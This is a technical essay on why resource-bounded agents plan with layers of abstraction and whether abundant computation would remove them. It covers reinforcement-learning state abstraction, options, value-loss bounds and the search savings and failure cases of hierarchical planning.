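# Why Resource-Bounded Agents Use Layers of Abstraction, and Whether Abundant Computation Would Remove Them

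## What a layer of abstraction is, and what the question asks

An abstraction is a description that treats different detailed situations, or different detailed sequences of action, as the same. A common explanation is that an agent (anything that perceives and acts) needs abstractions because it has limited time, memory and experience, and a coarse description takes less of these to use than a fine one. If that were the whole explanation, an agent with enough computing power could do without abstraction.

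In *The Value of Abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) use the example of a hiker to explain why abstraction is needed. At sunset the hiker is west of a river that runs south through a forest, and camp is in a clearing just east of the river. With abstraction, the hiker can plan to cross the river and then walk to camp. Without it, the hiker would have to plan movements such as turning the left leg by 25 degrees and setting the foot down beside a particular rock. Ho and colleagues say this is difficult because learning about the forest takes time and experience, and working out a route takes memory and thought. Both demands grow exponentially as the problem grows.

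*Reducing Agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the same trade-off for a computer and calls it fundamental to abstractions. Each step up a layer loses some detail, and with it some accuracy, but makes the computation simpler. Someone could in principle describe a computer quark by quark, but the calculation would take absurdly long, and using atoms or molecules would hardly be better. An engineer can reason about small circuits in terms of transistors, and about a whole processor in terms of logic gates, adders and registers. Many layers further up, people talk about a friend's photographs on Facebook. The post also cautions that most of the possible next layers would be useless, so finding a good one takes work, and that abstractions outside mathematics always leak, meaning that some omitted detail turns out to matter.

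An agent can ignore details that make no difference to its task without losing accuracy. The post, an informal essay, overlooks this in one place, where it treats lost detail as lost accuracy. We need more precise terms to distinguish the details that affect the task from those that don't.

### The terms

Much of that vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Its usual model of a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines one by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, a discount factor, and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. For the hiker, a state is an exact position and posture in an exact forest, an action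 is one small movement, and the reward might be 1 on reaching the tent and 0 until then.

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent that receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … tries to maximise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum from following it. If γ is 0.999, a reward of 1 that the hiker reaches after 1,000 small steps is worth about 0.37 at the outset, and the same reward reached after 1,200 steps is worth about 0.30.

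The ground level of a problem is the most detailed description under discussion. In the hiker's problem, it consists of exact positions and single movements. People can choose a different ground level, as a physiologist would by going down to muscle fibres or a physicist by going down to quarks. An agent can therefore use no abstraction relative to one ground level and a great deal relative to another.

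A state abstraction is a mapping, written φ, that groups ground states into fewer abstract states. In Abel's version of the story, the hiker needs only six abstract states, including three stretches of wood west of the river, the bridge and the camp. The abstraction leaves out the weather, the direction the hiker faces, and the hiker's physical and mental condition. An agent that sees only the abstract state must choose the same action everywhere inside it. The hiker could not cross a whole stretch of wood by repeating one fixed leg movement, so states this coarse need coarser actions too.

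*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines abstract actions called options, each of which can stand for many ground actions. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the ground actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. The hiker's option "cross the bridge" might start anywhere within sight of the bridge, pick each footstep according to where the hiker stands, and end on the east bank. The hiker considers only the river when deciding to cross, and the option's policy then picks footsteps that avoid the loose planks. The paper treats a single ground action as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can mix both kinds in one plan.

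Options can also select other options, and an agent can group abstract states again. Each resulting level is a layer, built from the units of the level below. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, which involves finding a telephone, dialling each digit and contracting the muscles that lift the receiver. However many layers an agent has, it produces one stream of ground actions. Sutton and colleagues call the rule that generates this stream the flat policy, so even an agent with many layers has a flat policy. A flat agent is one with no hierarchy built into its design, which chooses ground actions directly.

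An abstraction's value loss is the difference in value between the best policy of all and the best policy the abstraction can express. Suppose a shortcut through the trees would bring the hiker home in 1,000 steps, but the six-state description cannot express it, and the best route it can express takes 1,200. The best policy of all has a value of 0.37 and the best one the hiker can express has a value of 0.30, so the value loss is about 0.07. To cover all starting states s₀, Abel averages V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) over them for each policy π that the abstraction can express, and takes the smallest average. Here V* is the value of the best policy of all, and V^π is the value of π.

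When he combines abstract states with options, he uses a stricter version of value loss, measured at the worst ground state instead of the average starting state, and he bounds the loss in this form. He also has to restrict the options, because the value of a spot in the forest generally depends on which option the hiker is carrying out there. Each option can start only inside one abstract state and ends when the hiker leaves that state. A small value loss guarantees that a good policy exists within the description, but the agent may still fail to find it.

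A lossless abstraction is one whose value loss is zero for the task at hand. Abel's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Only the agent's distance along the hallway matters, so a hall 20 squares wide and 100 long can be reduced from 2,000 states to 100 without losing any reward. The hiker can likewise ignore the drifting clouds, the breeze and a passing bird. Whether an abstraction is lossless depends on the task, since a birdwatcher on the same path could not ignore the bird.

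### Agents with limits

A resource-bounded agent is one whose computation, memory or time limits what it can work out before acting. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Among other means, he considered that an organism may deliberately simplify its model of a situation to bring the model within its capacity. Someone selling a house may only sort offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A chess player may look only for positions that are clearly won. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 of some 10²⁴ legal continuations of sixteen moves. Two positions and a rough count are thin evidence, but the saving would still be large even if the count were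 badly wrong. Simon's name for the idea, bounded rationality, first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

Simon described how limited agents choose but left open what the best possible limited agent would be. Russell and Subramanian proposed an answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given its information. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so they rank programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments it faces.

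In one of their simpler results, an agent has a stock of ready-made decision procedures and a known deadline, and the bounded-optimal program is the best procedure that finishes in time. Three procedures in their illustrations have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds to run. With a three-second deadline, the agent uses the crudest, and with a six-second deadline, the middle one. From seven seconds on, it uses the best of the three, and more time brings no further improvement. If the quick procedures are quick because they work from coarse descriptions, a longer deadline moves the agent toward finer ones, though not necessarily all the way to the ground level. Abel similarly expects that the hiker can use a more detailed picture as thinking time or data grows.

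### What "removing abstraction" could mean

The claim that more computation would remove abstraction could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the agent would use no lossy summaries. It could still group states as long as doing so didn't reduce its reward. A hiker who takes the shortcut and ignores the clouds meets this standard.

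A different claim is that the agent would have no built-in hierarchy, and so no separate planner that chooses among options and no module for crossing bridges. Such an agent is flat by design, but it might still learn an internal pattern that stands for "near the bridge". Built-in layers need not cause any loss. In Abel's analysis, the loss falls to zero if every abstract state has an option as good as the best one.

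The most radical claim is that the agent would have no high-level concepts. Nothing in its workings would stand for the river, the bridge or the camp, and it would use only ground states and ground actions. Such an agent would also have no lossy summaries and no hierarchy, but an agent can lack both and still have high-level concepts. For example, a hiker who has memorised every rock could choose each step directly, walk the best possible route, and tell a companion that camp is across the river. The hiker's route doesn't depend on a lossy summary or a layered planner, but the hiker still has the concept of a camp.

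### How much computing is "abundant"

The word "abundant" is just as loose. It might mean a million times today's computation, which can be a small gain for exhaustive search. Simon's figure of 10²⁴ continuations over sixteen moves works out to about 32 possibilities per move, so a millionfold increase would extend complete lookahead by only four moves, two for each player. A program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long would still take 10⁴⁴ times too long. The same increase could be enough to solve a smaller problem, or to finish with a method that does not try every possibility.

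Abundant computation might also mean the most that physics allows. This budget is vastly larger but still finite, because any machine has a finite amount of matter, energy and time. The machine is also part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents inside their environment, points out that such agents must rely on models that fit within the environment they model. The hiker's memory is a small part of the forest, and a record of every detail of the forest would have to fit inside it. Unless the world is repetitive enough to compress exactly, an agent whose ground level is the whole world has to leave something out. This size constraint doesn't matter for a problem much smaller than the world, such as a chess position.

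The last possibility is unlimited computation. No machine could have it, but theorists have long reasoned as if agents did. It is assumed both for the perfectly rational agent, which Russell and Subramanian reject as a standard, and in the traditional models that *Embedded Agency* criticises, where the agent stands apart from its environment and can model it in every detail. The idealisation is still a useful test, because a reason for abstraction that holds even here cannot depend on a shortage of computation. The agent's information is still limited. Russell and Subramanian note that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, and a hiker with unlimited time to think may still never have seen the far bank of the river.

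## How each layer loses accuracy, and how losses add up

Suppose the hiker is on the west bank, one step north or south of the bridge, with enough daylight for one more step. Reaching the bridge earns a reward of 1. A state abstraction that combines both spots into one abstract state, "riverbank", makes the hiker use the same rule for choosing a step in both. A hiker who always steps south reaches the bridge from the northern spot but earns nothing from the southern one. If both starting spots are equally likely, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5, a value loss of 0.5. Choosing between north and south by coin toss gives the same average. More thinking doesn't help while the hiker keeps this description, because it omits whether the bridge is to the north or the south.

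The loss arises only because the two spots require different actions. If both were north of the bridge, stepping south would be right in both, whatever their other differences. An option can also remove the loss, because its policy uses the ground state while it runs. "Walk to the bridge" works from either side, even though the hiker chooses it without noticing which side they are on.

### Groupings that lose nothing

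Researchers usually decide whether two states are alike enough to group by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and then following some policy. The optimal Q-value, written Q*, assumes the best policy afterwards. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the existing proposals into five classes, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate and apply. From the strictest test to the loosest, two states may share a group if:

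- every action brings the same reward and the same chance of moving into each group;
- every action has the same Q-value under every policy;
- every action has the same optimal Q-value;
- the best action is the same and has the same value;
- the best action is the same.

Planning in the smaller problem gives an optimal policy for the full problem under every test except the loosest, which requires only that all the states in a group share a best action. A grouping that passes this test can express the optimal policy with no loss of value, but the planner may not find that policy.

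Suppose the best action in two clearings is to walk east, which is worth 1 from the dry clearing and 0.1 from the boggy one. A planner that treats the clearings as a single state, weighting them equally, assigns that state a value of 0.55. At a fork, the hiker can walk to the dry clearing or take a road worth 0.6. Ignoring discounting, the planner chooses the road because 0.6 is more than 0.55, and the hiker loses 0.4 in value. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search among policies directly may still work with such groups.

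Their example is a grid world whose states have a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter can each take d values, so the number of states grows with d². Changing the colour achieves nothing, but the penalty for changing it depends on the current colour, so a grouping of states that preserves all the optimal Q-values has to track colour, and its size grows with d. A grouping that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both the colour and the counter, so its size doesn't depend on d. A grouping that preserves only the best action keeps just the horizontal position, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

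Lossless groupings are hard to find, however. In many environments, no two states match exactly. Even when some do, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that testing for an exact match often requires the agent to solve the problem first. The grouping then saves no work on that problem. Walsh and colleagues accept the extra work of solving a few sample problems because the agent can reuse the grouping on later ones.

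### Grouping states that are nearly alike

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman relax the test by letting two states share a group if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that plans in the abstract problem and carries out the plan in the full one loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² from any starting state.

The proof has three steps. Merging the states can shift each Q-value by up to ε, and because each estimate builds on estimates for later steps, the errors accumulate to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1−γ). The planner may overrate a poor action by that amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) in value. The agent can lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ), giving 2ε/(1−γ)².

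With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100. The highest possible value is also 100, which an agent gets by earning 1 at every step. The bound then allows a loss of up to 20 when ε is 0.001. When ε is 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 200, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 100. Most of the allowed loss comes from the planner's mistaken estimates. If the agent already had the best policy its groups can express, it would lose at most 2ε per choice, or 0.2 in total for ε = 0.001.

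The agent can also compare rewards and transition probabilities without knowing the optimal Q-values, but the guarantee is much weaker. The bound becomes (2ε + 2γ(|S|−1)ε)/(1−γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states. For a hallway of 2,000 squares and γ = 0.99, that is about 4 billion times ε. All these bounds are zero when ε is zero, which agrees with the 2006 results for exact groupings. They also assume that the probabilities and rewards are known, so any error from scarce data adds to the loss.

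### Grouped states with options

The riverbank example suggests that coarse states do less harm when the agent has good options. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem to this effect for the restricted options described earlier, which start inside one abstract state and end when the agent leaves it. The paper's example is Four Rooms, a standard test problem in which an agent walks through a grid of four connected rooms. Each room is one abstract state, and each option is a way of leaving a room.

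For a ground state s and an option o, let Q*(s, o) be the expected reward from running o until it leaves the room and acting optimally ever after. Let o* be the option that follows the best policy until it leaves the room. The theorem requires every abstract state to have at least one option o for which

Q*(s, o*) − Q*(s, o) ≤ ε

at every ground state s inside it. The value loss, measured at the worst ground state, is then at most ε/(1−γ).

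This follows from replacing an optimal agent's behaviour one option at a time. If the agent runs one of the near-best options and then acts optimally, it loses at most ε, by assumption. If it runs two, the second also loses at most ε, but at least one step later, so discounting reduces that loss to at most γε. After k options the total loss is at most ε + γε + … + γ^(k−1)ε, which stays below ε/(1−γ) however large k is.

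With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.1, and an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1. A loss of 1 is one per cent of the total for an agent that could earn 1 at every step, but it is the whole reward for the hiker, who earns 1 only once, at the tent. The hiker's discount factor was 0.999, so even an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 1, which is more than the 0.37 that the best route is worth.

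The proof treats every option as lasting a single step. If every option lasts at least ten steps, the second error counts for at most γ¹⁰ε, and for γ = 0.99 the same argument gives a bound of about 10.5ε instead of 100ε. But ε may be larger for longer options, because it measures the shortfall over a whole option.

Conversely, Abel and colleagues prove that if the value loss is at most η, every abstract state must have an option within η of the best. One room with only poor exits is therefore enough to make the value loss large. If the best available option in the worst room falls short of the best possible one by ε, the two theorems together imply a value loss between ε and 100ε when γ = 0.99.

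The bound contains no term for how coarse the states are. Abel (2020), in a blog post also titled *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, concludes that the options alone determine how good a policy the agent can express, while the grouping determines which options are available. He argues that an abstraction should let an agent with unlimited experience or computation behave well.

Abel and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm in Four Rooms with different sets of options. Given one near-best option per room, the algorithm found a near-optimal policy from few samples. With randomly chosen options, it failed to find a good policy even with a budget of a million samples. Four Rooms is a toy problem, but the theory predicts this kind of failure, since extra samples can't add a missing policy to the set the agent can express.

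### Stacking the layers

A hierarchy of depth n repeats this pairing of grouped states with options n times, each time grouping the states of the level below. Abel and colleagues define the hierarchy's value loss as the gap between the optimal value and the value of the best policy the top level can express, measured at the ground state where that gap is largest.

Their theorem on such hierarchies rests on two assumptions.

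1. For every level and every policy at that level, the value computed there differs from the value of the same policy one level down by at most a constant κ, at every state.
2. For every level below the top, take the policy that performs best in the original problem. The next level up can express a policy whose value, measured at the lower level, is within a constant ℓ of it.

The value loss of n layers is at most n(κ + ℓ) if each layer meets two assumptions. The first limits how much the layer distorts the agent's estimates, and the second limits how many good policies it rules out.

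The proof for two layers adds up four possible losses. The best policy that the first layer can express is within ℓ of the optimum, where ℓ can come from the ε/(1−γ) bound. Evaluating that policy at the first level instead of the ground level adds an error of up to κ. Replacing it with a similar policy at the second level loses up to another ℓ, and evaluating the new policy at the ground level adds up to another κ. The total loss is at most 2κ + 2ℓ.

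If ℓ = 0.1, the bound for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, and κ = 0.02, then one layer may lose up to 0.12, three layers 0.36, and ten layers 1.2. Each layer adds the same amount to the bound, so the bound grows linearly with the number of layers.

That linear growth depends on assumptions that Abel and colleagues don't prove, though they strongly suspect the assumptions hold given the right choice of states, options and abstract models. They also write out the proof only for two layers and state that induction extends it. Repeating the argument literally for a third layer means carrying values from the ground up to the second level and back down, which uses κ four more times instead of once. The growth therefore looks linear in ℓ but may be faster in κ.

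### When each part is optimal and the whole is not

The value loss of a hierarchy concerns only the best policy it can express, and an agent can lose more if it works out each part separately. Dietterich (2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimality in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper on MAXQ, which splits a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that respects the hierarchy earns more. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

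An agent starts in one of two rooms joined by two doors, and its goal is in the other room. The near door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away in the opposite direction, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. The subtask "leave the room" is defined without reference to the goal, so its best solution is to use the near door. The resulting policy is recursively optimal and takes 13 steps to reach the goal. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the far door and takes 9 steps. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the discounted returns are about 0.89 and 0.92.

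The hierarchy allows both doors, so the agent loses about 0.04 only because it judged the exit without considering what came next. Abel and colleagues' condition avoids this mistake because Q*(s, o) includes everything the agent can earn after the option ends. By that measure, the near door has a shortfall of about 0.04 and the far door has none.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses a similar example, notes that local solutions generalise more easily because they depend only on the local state. An agent that has learned to leave the room by the nearest door can reuse the skill for any destination. MAXQ lets a designer pass selected facts to a subtask. If "leave the room" receives the position of the goal, the agent can learn to take the far door, but it then has to learn the subtask for each goal position.

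A hierarchically optimal policy is the best only among policies that fit the hierarchy. If the shortest route to the goal is through a window and every subtask uses a door, no such policy can take that route. The theorem on stacked layers uses a stricter standard, because it compares the agent with the best of all policies, including those the hierarchy rules out.

### Abstract models that the agent can carry out

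The results on options start with the ground problem and restrict what the agent can do in it. An agent that plans at a high level also needs a model that predicts the outcome of an abstract action such as "cross the wood". In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) start with such a model and ask which ways of acting in the ground problem its abstract actions should represent.

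Their abstract model has its own states, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. Each abstract state corresponds to a block of ground states. An abstract action is realizable if some option in the ground problem meets two conditions from every ground state where the agent might enter the block. The option must collect nearly the predicted reward inside the block, within a tolerance α, and reach each neighbouring block with nearly the predicted discounted probability, within a tolerance β. Because later arrivals are discounted more, the model must accurately predict travel times as well as destinations.

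The time to cross a block depends on where the agent enters, so Cipollone and colleagues let the model's predictions depend on the previous block too. This helps when different neighbours lead to different entrances, but not when one neighbour leads to two entrances that are far apart. In one of their grids, the agent needs 11 steps to cross a block from one entrance and 21 from the other. With γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of arrival are about 0.57 and 0.34. If the model predicts 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the crossing is realizable from the nearer entrance but not from the farther one, so that abstract action fails the test.

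The two-room problem has the same defect if the whole second room is one block. Both doors lead into it from the same neighbouring block, but the goal is 10 steps from one door and 4 from the other. Splitting the second room into two blocks, one behind each door, lets the abstract plan specify which door to use. The agent can then solve each block separately without choosing a door that makes the whole route longer.

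Cipollone and colleagues prove that carrying out an abstract plan earns at most

α/(1−γ)² + β|S̄|/((1−γ)²(1−γ̄))

less than the model predicts, where |S̄| is the number of abstract states and γ̄ is the model's discount factor. The number of ground states doesn't appear, and it may even be infinite. A model that predicted no reward at all would pass the test trivially, so they also require the model to be optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates what an option can achieve. With both conditions, the best abstract plan gives a near-optimal ground policy.

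The formal definition scales both tolerances by 1−γ. Without that scaling, the reward term is the usual ε/(1−γ), where ε is the reward shortfall within one block. The arrival term penalizes a shortfall more heavily, because an agent that fails to arrive may lose all later reward. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and ten abstract states, an unscaled arrival shortfall of 0.01 gives a loss bound of 100, the most reward an agent can earn.

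Cipollone and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the options from experience and corrects abstract rewards that are far too high. The algorithm takes the division into blocks as given, so it can't repair a bad one.

### Worst cases and actual losses

The ε/(1−γ) bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because some problems reach it. For example, suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms forever, crossing in one step each time. The best option earns 1 per crossing, but the only one available to the agent earns 0.999. With γ = 0.99, the agent collects 99.9 instead of 100, a loss of 0.1, which is exactly the bound.

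For ε = 0.001, the general bound permits a loss of 1, but an agent can lose that much only if it makes the full error at every choice, chooses at every step and never finishes. The hiker does none of these. If the route never returns to an abstract state it has left, the hiker chooses at most six options before the journey ends, because the forest has six abstract states. The loss is therefore at most 6ε, or 0.006.

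Abel and colleagues measured the loss in five small problems, using options that meet their condition. The values are for the starting state.

| Problem | Best policy of all | Best policy with the options | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Lava Maze | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Random | 76.12 | 72.12 | 4.00 |
| Hanoi | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Taxi | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The loss is about 11 per cent of the achievable value in Hanoi, 5 per cent in the randomly generated problem and 1 per cent in the two mazes. In Taxi it is zero to two decimal places. The researchers built the options from knowledge of the optimal policy, so the figures show how little a good abstraction can lose, but not how much an agent would lose with options it discovered itself.

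A layer doesn't have to lose accuracy, because the bound is zero when ε is zero. If κ and ℓ are zero at every level, n(κ + ℓ) is zero for a stack of any height. Cipollone and colleagues show that a model with zero tolerances can compress time as well as merge equivalent states, and that its best plan is optimal in the ground problem if the model is also optimistic.

An agent that still sees the ground states can also guarantee zero value loss by keeping its ground actions and adding options to them. Every policy it could express before remains available, however poor the options are. But as Abel and colleagues point out, the agent then has more choices at each step and must search the full space of policies.

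## How layers save computation, and when they do not

An agent that keeps all its ground actions can still act as well as ever, but it may take too long to work out what to do. Suppose the hiker plans 16 steps ahead and has 10 choices at each step. There are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost four months. Now suppose the hiker knows four subgoals, each four steps beyond the one before, with the last one at camp. The hiker can search each stretch separately. Each stretch has 10⁴ sequences, so the total is 40,000, which the same computer would check in 40 microseconds.

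Ho and colleagues call branching the major problem for planning by forward simulation, because each further step multiplies the number of plans to evaluate. With subgoals, this multiplication stops after four steps, and the computation for each stretch between subgoals adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

The figure of 40,000 leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) includes it. If a plan splits into k stretches of k steps each, the agent solves one abstract problem of k steps and then k detailed ones. The total computation is (k + 1)f(k), where f(k) is the computation needed to search k steps ahead. For the hiker, that is 5 × 10⁴, or 50,000, sequences if the abstract problem also offers 10 choices per step. If the hiker chose among 100 possible landmarks at each abstract step, the abstract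 search alone would cover 10⁸ sequences, 2,500 times as many as the four stretches together.

The agent can also split each stretch again. If every abstract step stands for k steps at the level below, and the top level has only k steps, the total computation is f(k) × (n − 1)/(k − 1). The table gives the number of sequences for 10 choices per step at every level, with k = 2 in the last column.

| Length of plan | No layers | One abstract level | Many levels |
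|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 10¹⁶ | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| 64 steps | 10⁶⁴ | 900 million | 6,300 |
| 256 steps | 10²⁵⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 25,500 |

A single abstract level reduces the exponent to its square root, which saves a lot of computation but still leaves exponential growth. With many levels, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Montgomery and Durfee add that if a separate agent handles each stretch, all the stretches at one level together take no longer than one. Finding the 16-step plan then takes as long as checking 400 sequences instead of 1,500, although the total work is no smaller.

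### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Korf reached a similar result in *Planning as Search* (1987) by counting states instead of sequences. Suppose a problem has a million ground states, and m of them, evenly spread, serve as abstract states. The agent has stored courses of action that lead from one abstract state to another. It searches outward from the start until it meets an abstract state, which takes about 1,000,000/m states. It then searches among the m abstract states, and finally searches from there to the goal, which takes another 1,000,000/m. The total is smallest when m is about 1,400, at about 2,800 states instead of a million.

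For N ground states, one abstract level reduces the search from the order of N to the order of √N, and a full stack of levels reduces it to the order of log N. If each level has a tenth as many states as the one below, a million states would take six levels. Searching about 20 states at each level makes about 120 in all. The number of states within reach usually grows exponentially with distance, so when the amount of search is proportional to log N, it is also proportional to the length of the plan.

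Korf's count leaves out the work of computing and storing the courses of action between abstract states. Bacchus and Yang point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that a planner with these courses of action already stored adds detailed steps only at the beginning and end of the abstract plan. Most hierarchical planners have to add detailed steps between every two consecutive abstract steps.

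Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, analysed planners that fill every gap, and gave a set of conditions under which the search shrinks from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. As Montgomery and Durfee quote them, they amount to the following:

1. The number of levels is the logarithm, to base k, of the length of the solution.
2. Each level shortens the plan by the same factor, k.
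3. All the subproblems are the same size.
4. The hierarchical planner finds a shortest solution, or one that is longer by at most a constant factor.
5. The planner only ever has to undo choices inside the subproblem it is working on.

If even one of these conditions fails, the search can require much more computation. For example, if the hiker's subgoals are unevenly spaced, at 2, 2, 2 and 10 steps apart, the longest stretch alone has 10¹⁰ sequences.

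The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets all five conditions. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The first abstract level ignores the smallest disk, the next also ignores the second smallest, and so on until only the largest disk remains. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on the puzzle, its running time grew exponentially without abstraction and linearly with it. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) questions what this demonstrates, because the shortest solution doubles in length with each added disk. A planner whose running time is linear in the length of the solution still takes exponential time in the number of disks.

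They also doubt that many real applications meet the conditions. Knoblock had similarly conceded in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* (1990) that his assumptions were difficult to guarantee in general.

### When a stretch cannot be completed

The condition most likely to fail is the last one. The hiker may plan to cross the bridge, work out every footstep to the river, and find that the bridge has collapsed. The plan was sound at the abstract level, but no detailed plan fits it, so the hiker has to choose another abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang say a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without revising the abstract plan. The realizability test of Cipollone and colleagues (2025) is similar, but applies to uncertain environments and uses numerical tolerances instead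 of a yes-or-no criterion.

The amount of extra search a failure causes depends on how much finished work the agent throws away. Suppose each of the hiker's four stretches has an even chance of being passable, and the hiker must search 10⁴ sequences to find out whether it is. A hiker who discards the whole plan after each failure and starts again with new subgoals searches 30 stretches on average before four in a row succeed. A hiker who keeps the finished stretches and replaces only the one that failed searches 8 on average. With sixteen stretches, the averages are 131,070 and 32.

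Simon made this argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. An interruption therefore destroys only the unit Hora is working on. If each addition has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted, Hora adds about 1,170 parts and units for each finished watch, and Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long, but the ratio under these assumptions is about 2,000.

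Hora's method works because a finished unit stays intact while Hora builds the next one. Simon calls systems that roughly behave this way "nearly decomposable" because the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but between rooms only over days. An engineer can calculate the temperatures in one room over a few hours without considering the other rooms, and can calculate how temperatures change over the following days using a single temperature for each room.

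If the parts interact strongly, the saving disappears. Bacchus and Yang note that when r gaps of k steps interact, the planner has to solve them together, which means searching b^(rk) sequences if there are b choices per step. If the way the hiker crosses the river determines which path is passable afterwards, two of the four-step stretches become one problem with 10⁸ sequences. If all four stretches interact, the hiker has 10¹⁶ sequences to search, as many as without layers.

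To study backtracking by itself, Bacchus and Yang assume that the gaps are independent and equally long. Each abstract plan can be filled in at the next level in B different ways, and each resulting plan has a probability p of being workable one level further down. For the 16-step plan with many levels, and B = 4, their formulas give these averages:

| Chance that a plan is workable one level down | Sequences searched |
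|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | about 3,300 |
| 0.5 | about 7,000 |
| 0.1 | about 4,400 |

The planner does the most computation when p is near one half, because many plans then survive for several levels and it works out a lot of detail before they fail. It does less when nearly every plan is workable, because it meets few dead ends, or when hardly any is, because it discovers each dead end quickly.

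All these figures are far smaller than 10¹⁶, but they depend heavily on B. If there are 100 ways to fill in each plan and half of them are workable, the average rises to about 2 million. When p is between 1/B and 1, each additional level multiplies the search by roughly pB, in addition to the growth caused by a longer plan. B is typically large, so Bacchus and Yang expect most hierarchies without the downward refinement property to fall in this range. In their experiments with two existing planners, abstraction made planning more efficient only when most abstract plans were workable, and sometimes made it less efficient when they weren't.

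The order in which the agent settles the details also matters. For a given set of success probabilities, a hierarchy usually does better if the decisions most likely to fail are near the top. The hiker should find out whether the bridge is standing before planning any footsteps. An abstract level can also show that the real problem has no solution, which saves the agent from detailed planning. This works if the abstract problem is the real one with some obstacles left out, because a problem that can't be solved without those obstacles can't be solved with them.

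### Hierarchies that make planning slower

Backstrom and Jonsson show that a hierarchy can be disastrous even if every abstract plan is workable. Their example is equivalent to a puzzle with n lamps arranged in pairs, each with a left and a right lamp. All the lamps start off, and the goal is to have both lamps in the last pair on. The player can switch a left lamp only while both lamps in the previous pair are on, and a right lamp only while both are off. The lamps in the first pair can be switched at any time.

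The shortest solution takes n steps. The player turns on the right lamps from the last pair back to the first, then the left lamps from the first pair to the last. A hierarchical planner finds this solution if its top level contains only the last right lamp, the next level adds the last left lamp, and lower levels add the earlier pairs in the same way.

If the planner instead considers each left lamp before the right one, it decides at the top level to turn on the last left lamp and then the last right lamp. To do this, it must first turn the previous pair on and then off again. Each of those two tasks is a smaller copy of the whole puzzle, so the length of the plan for n lamps is L(n) = 2 + 2L(n − 2), which gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2. For 20 lamps the plan has 2,046 steps instead of 20, and for 40 lamps it has more than two million instead of 40.

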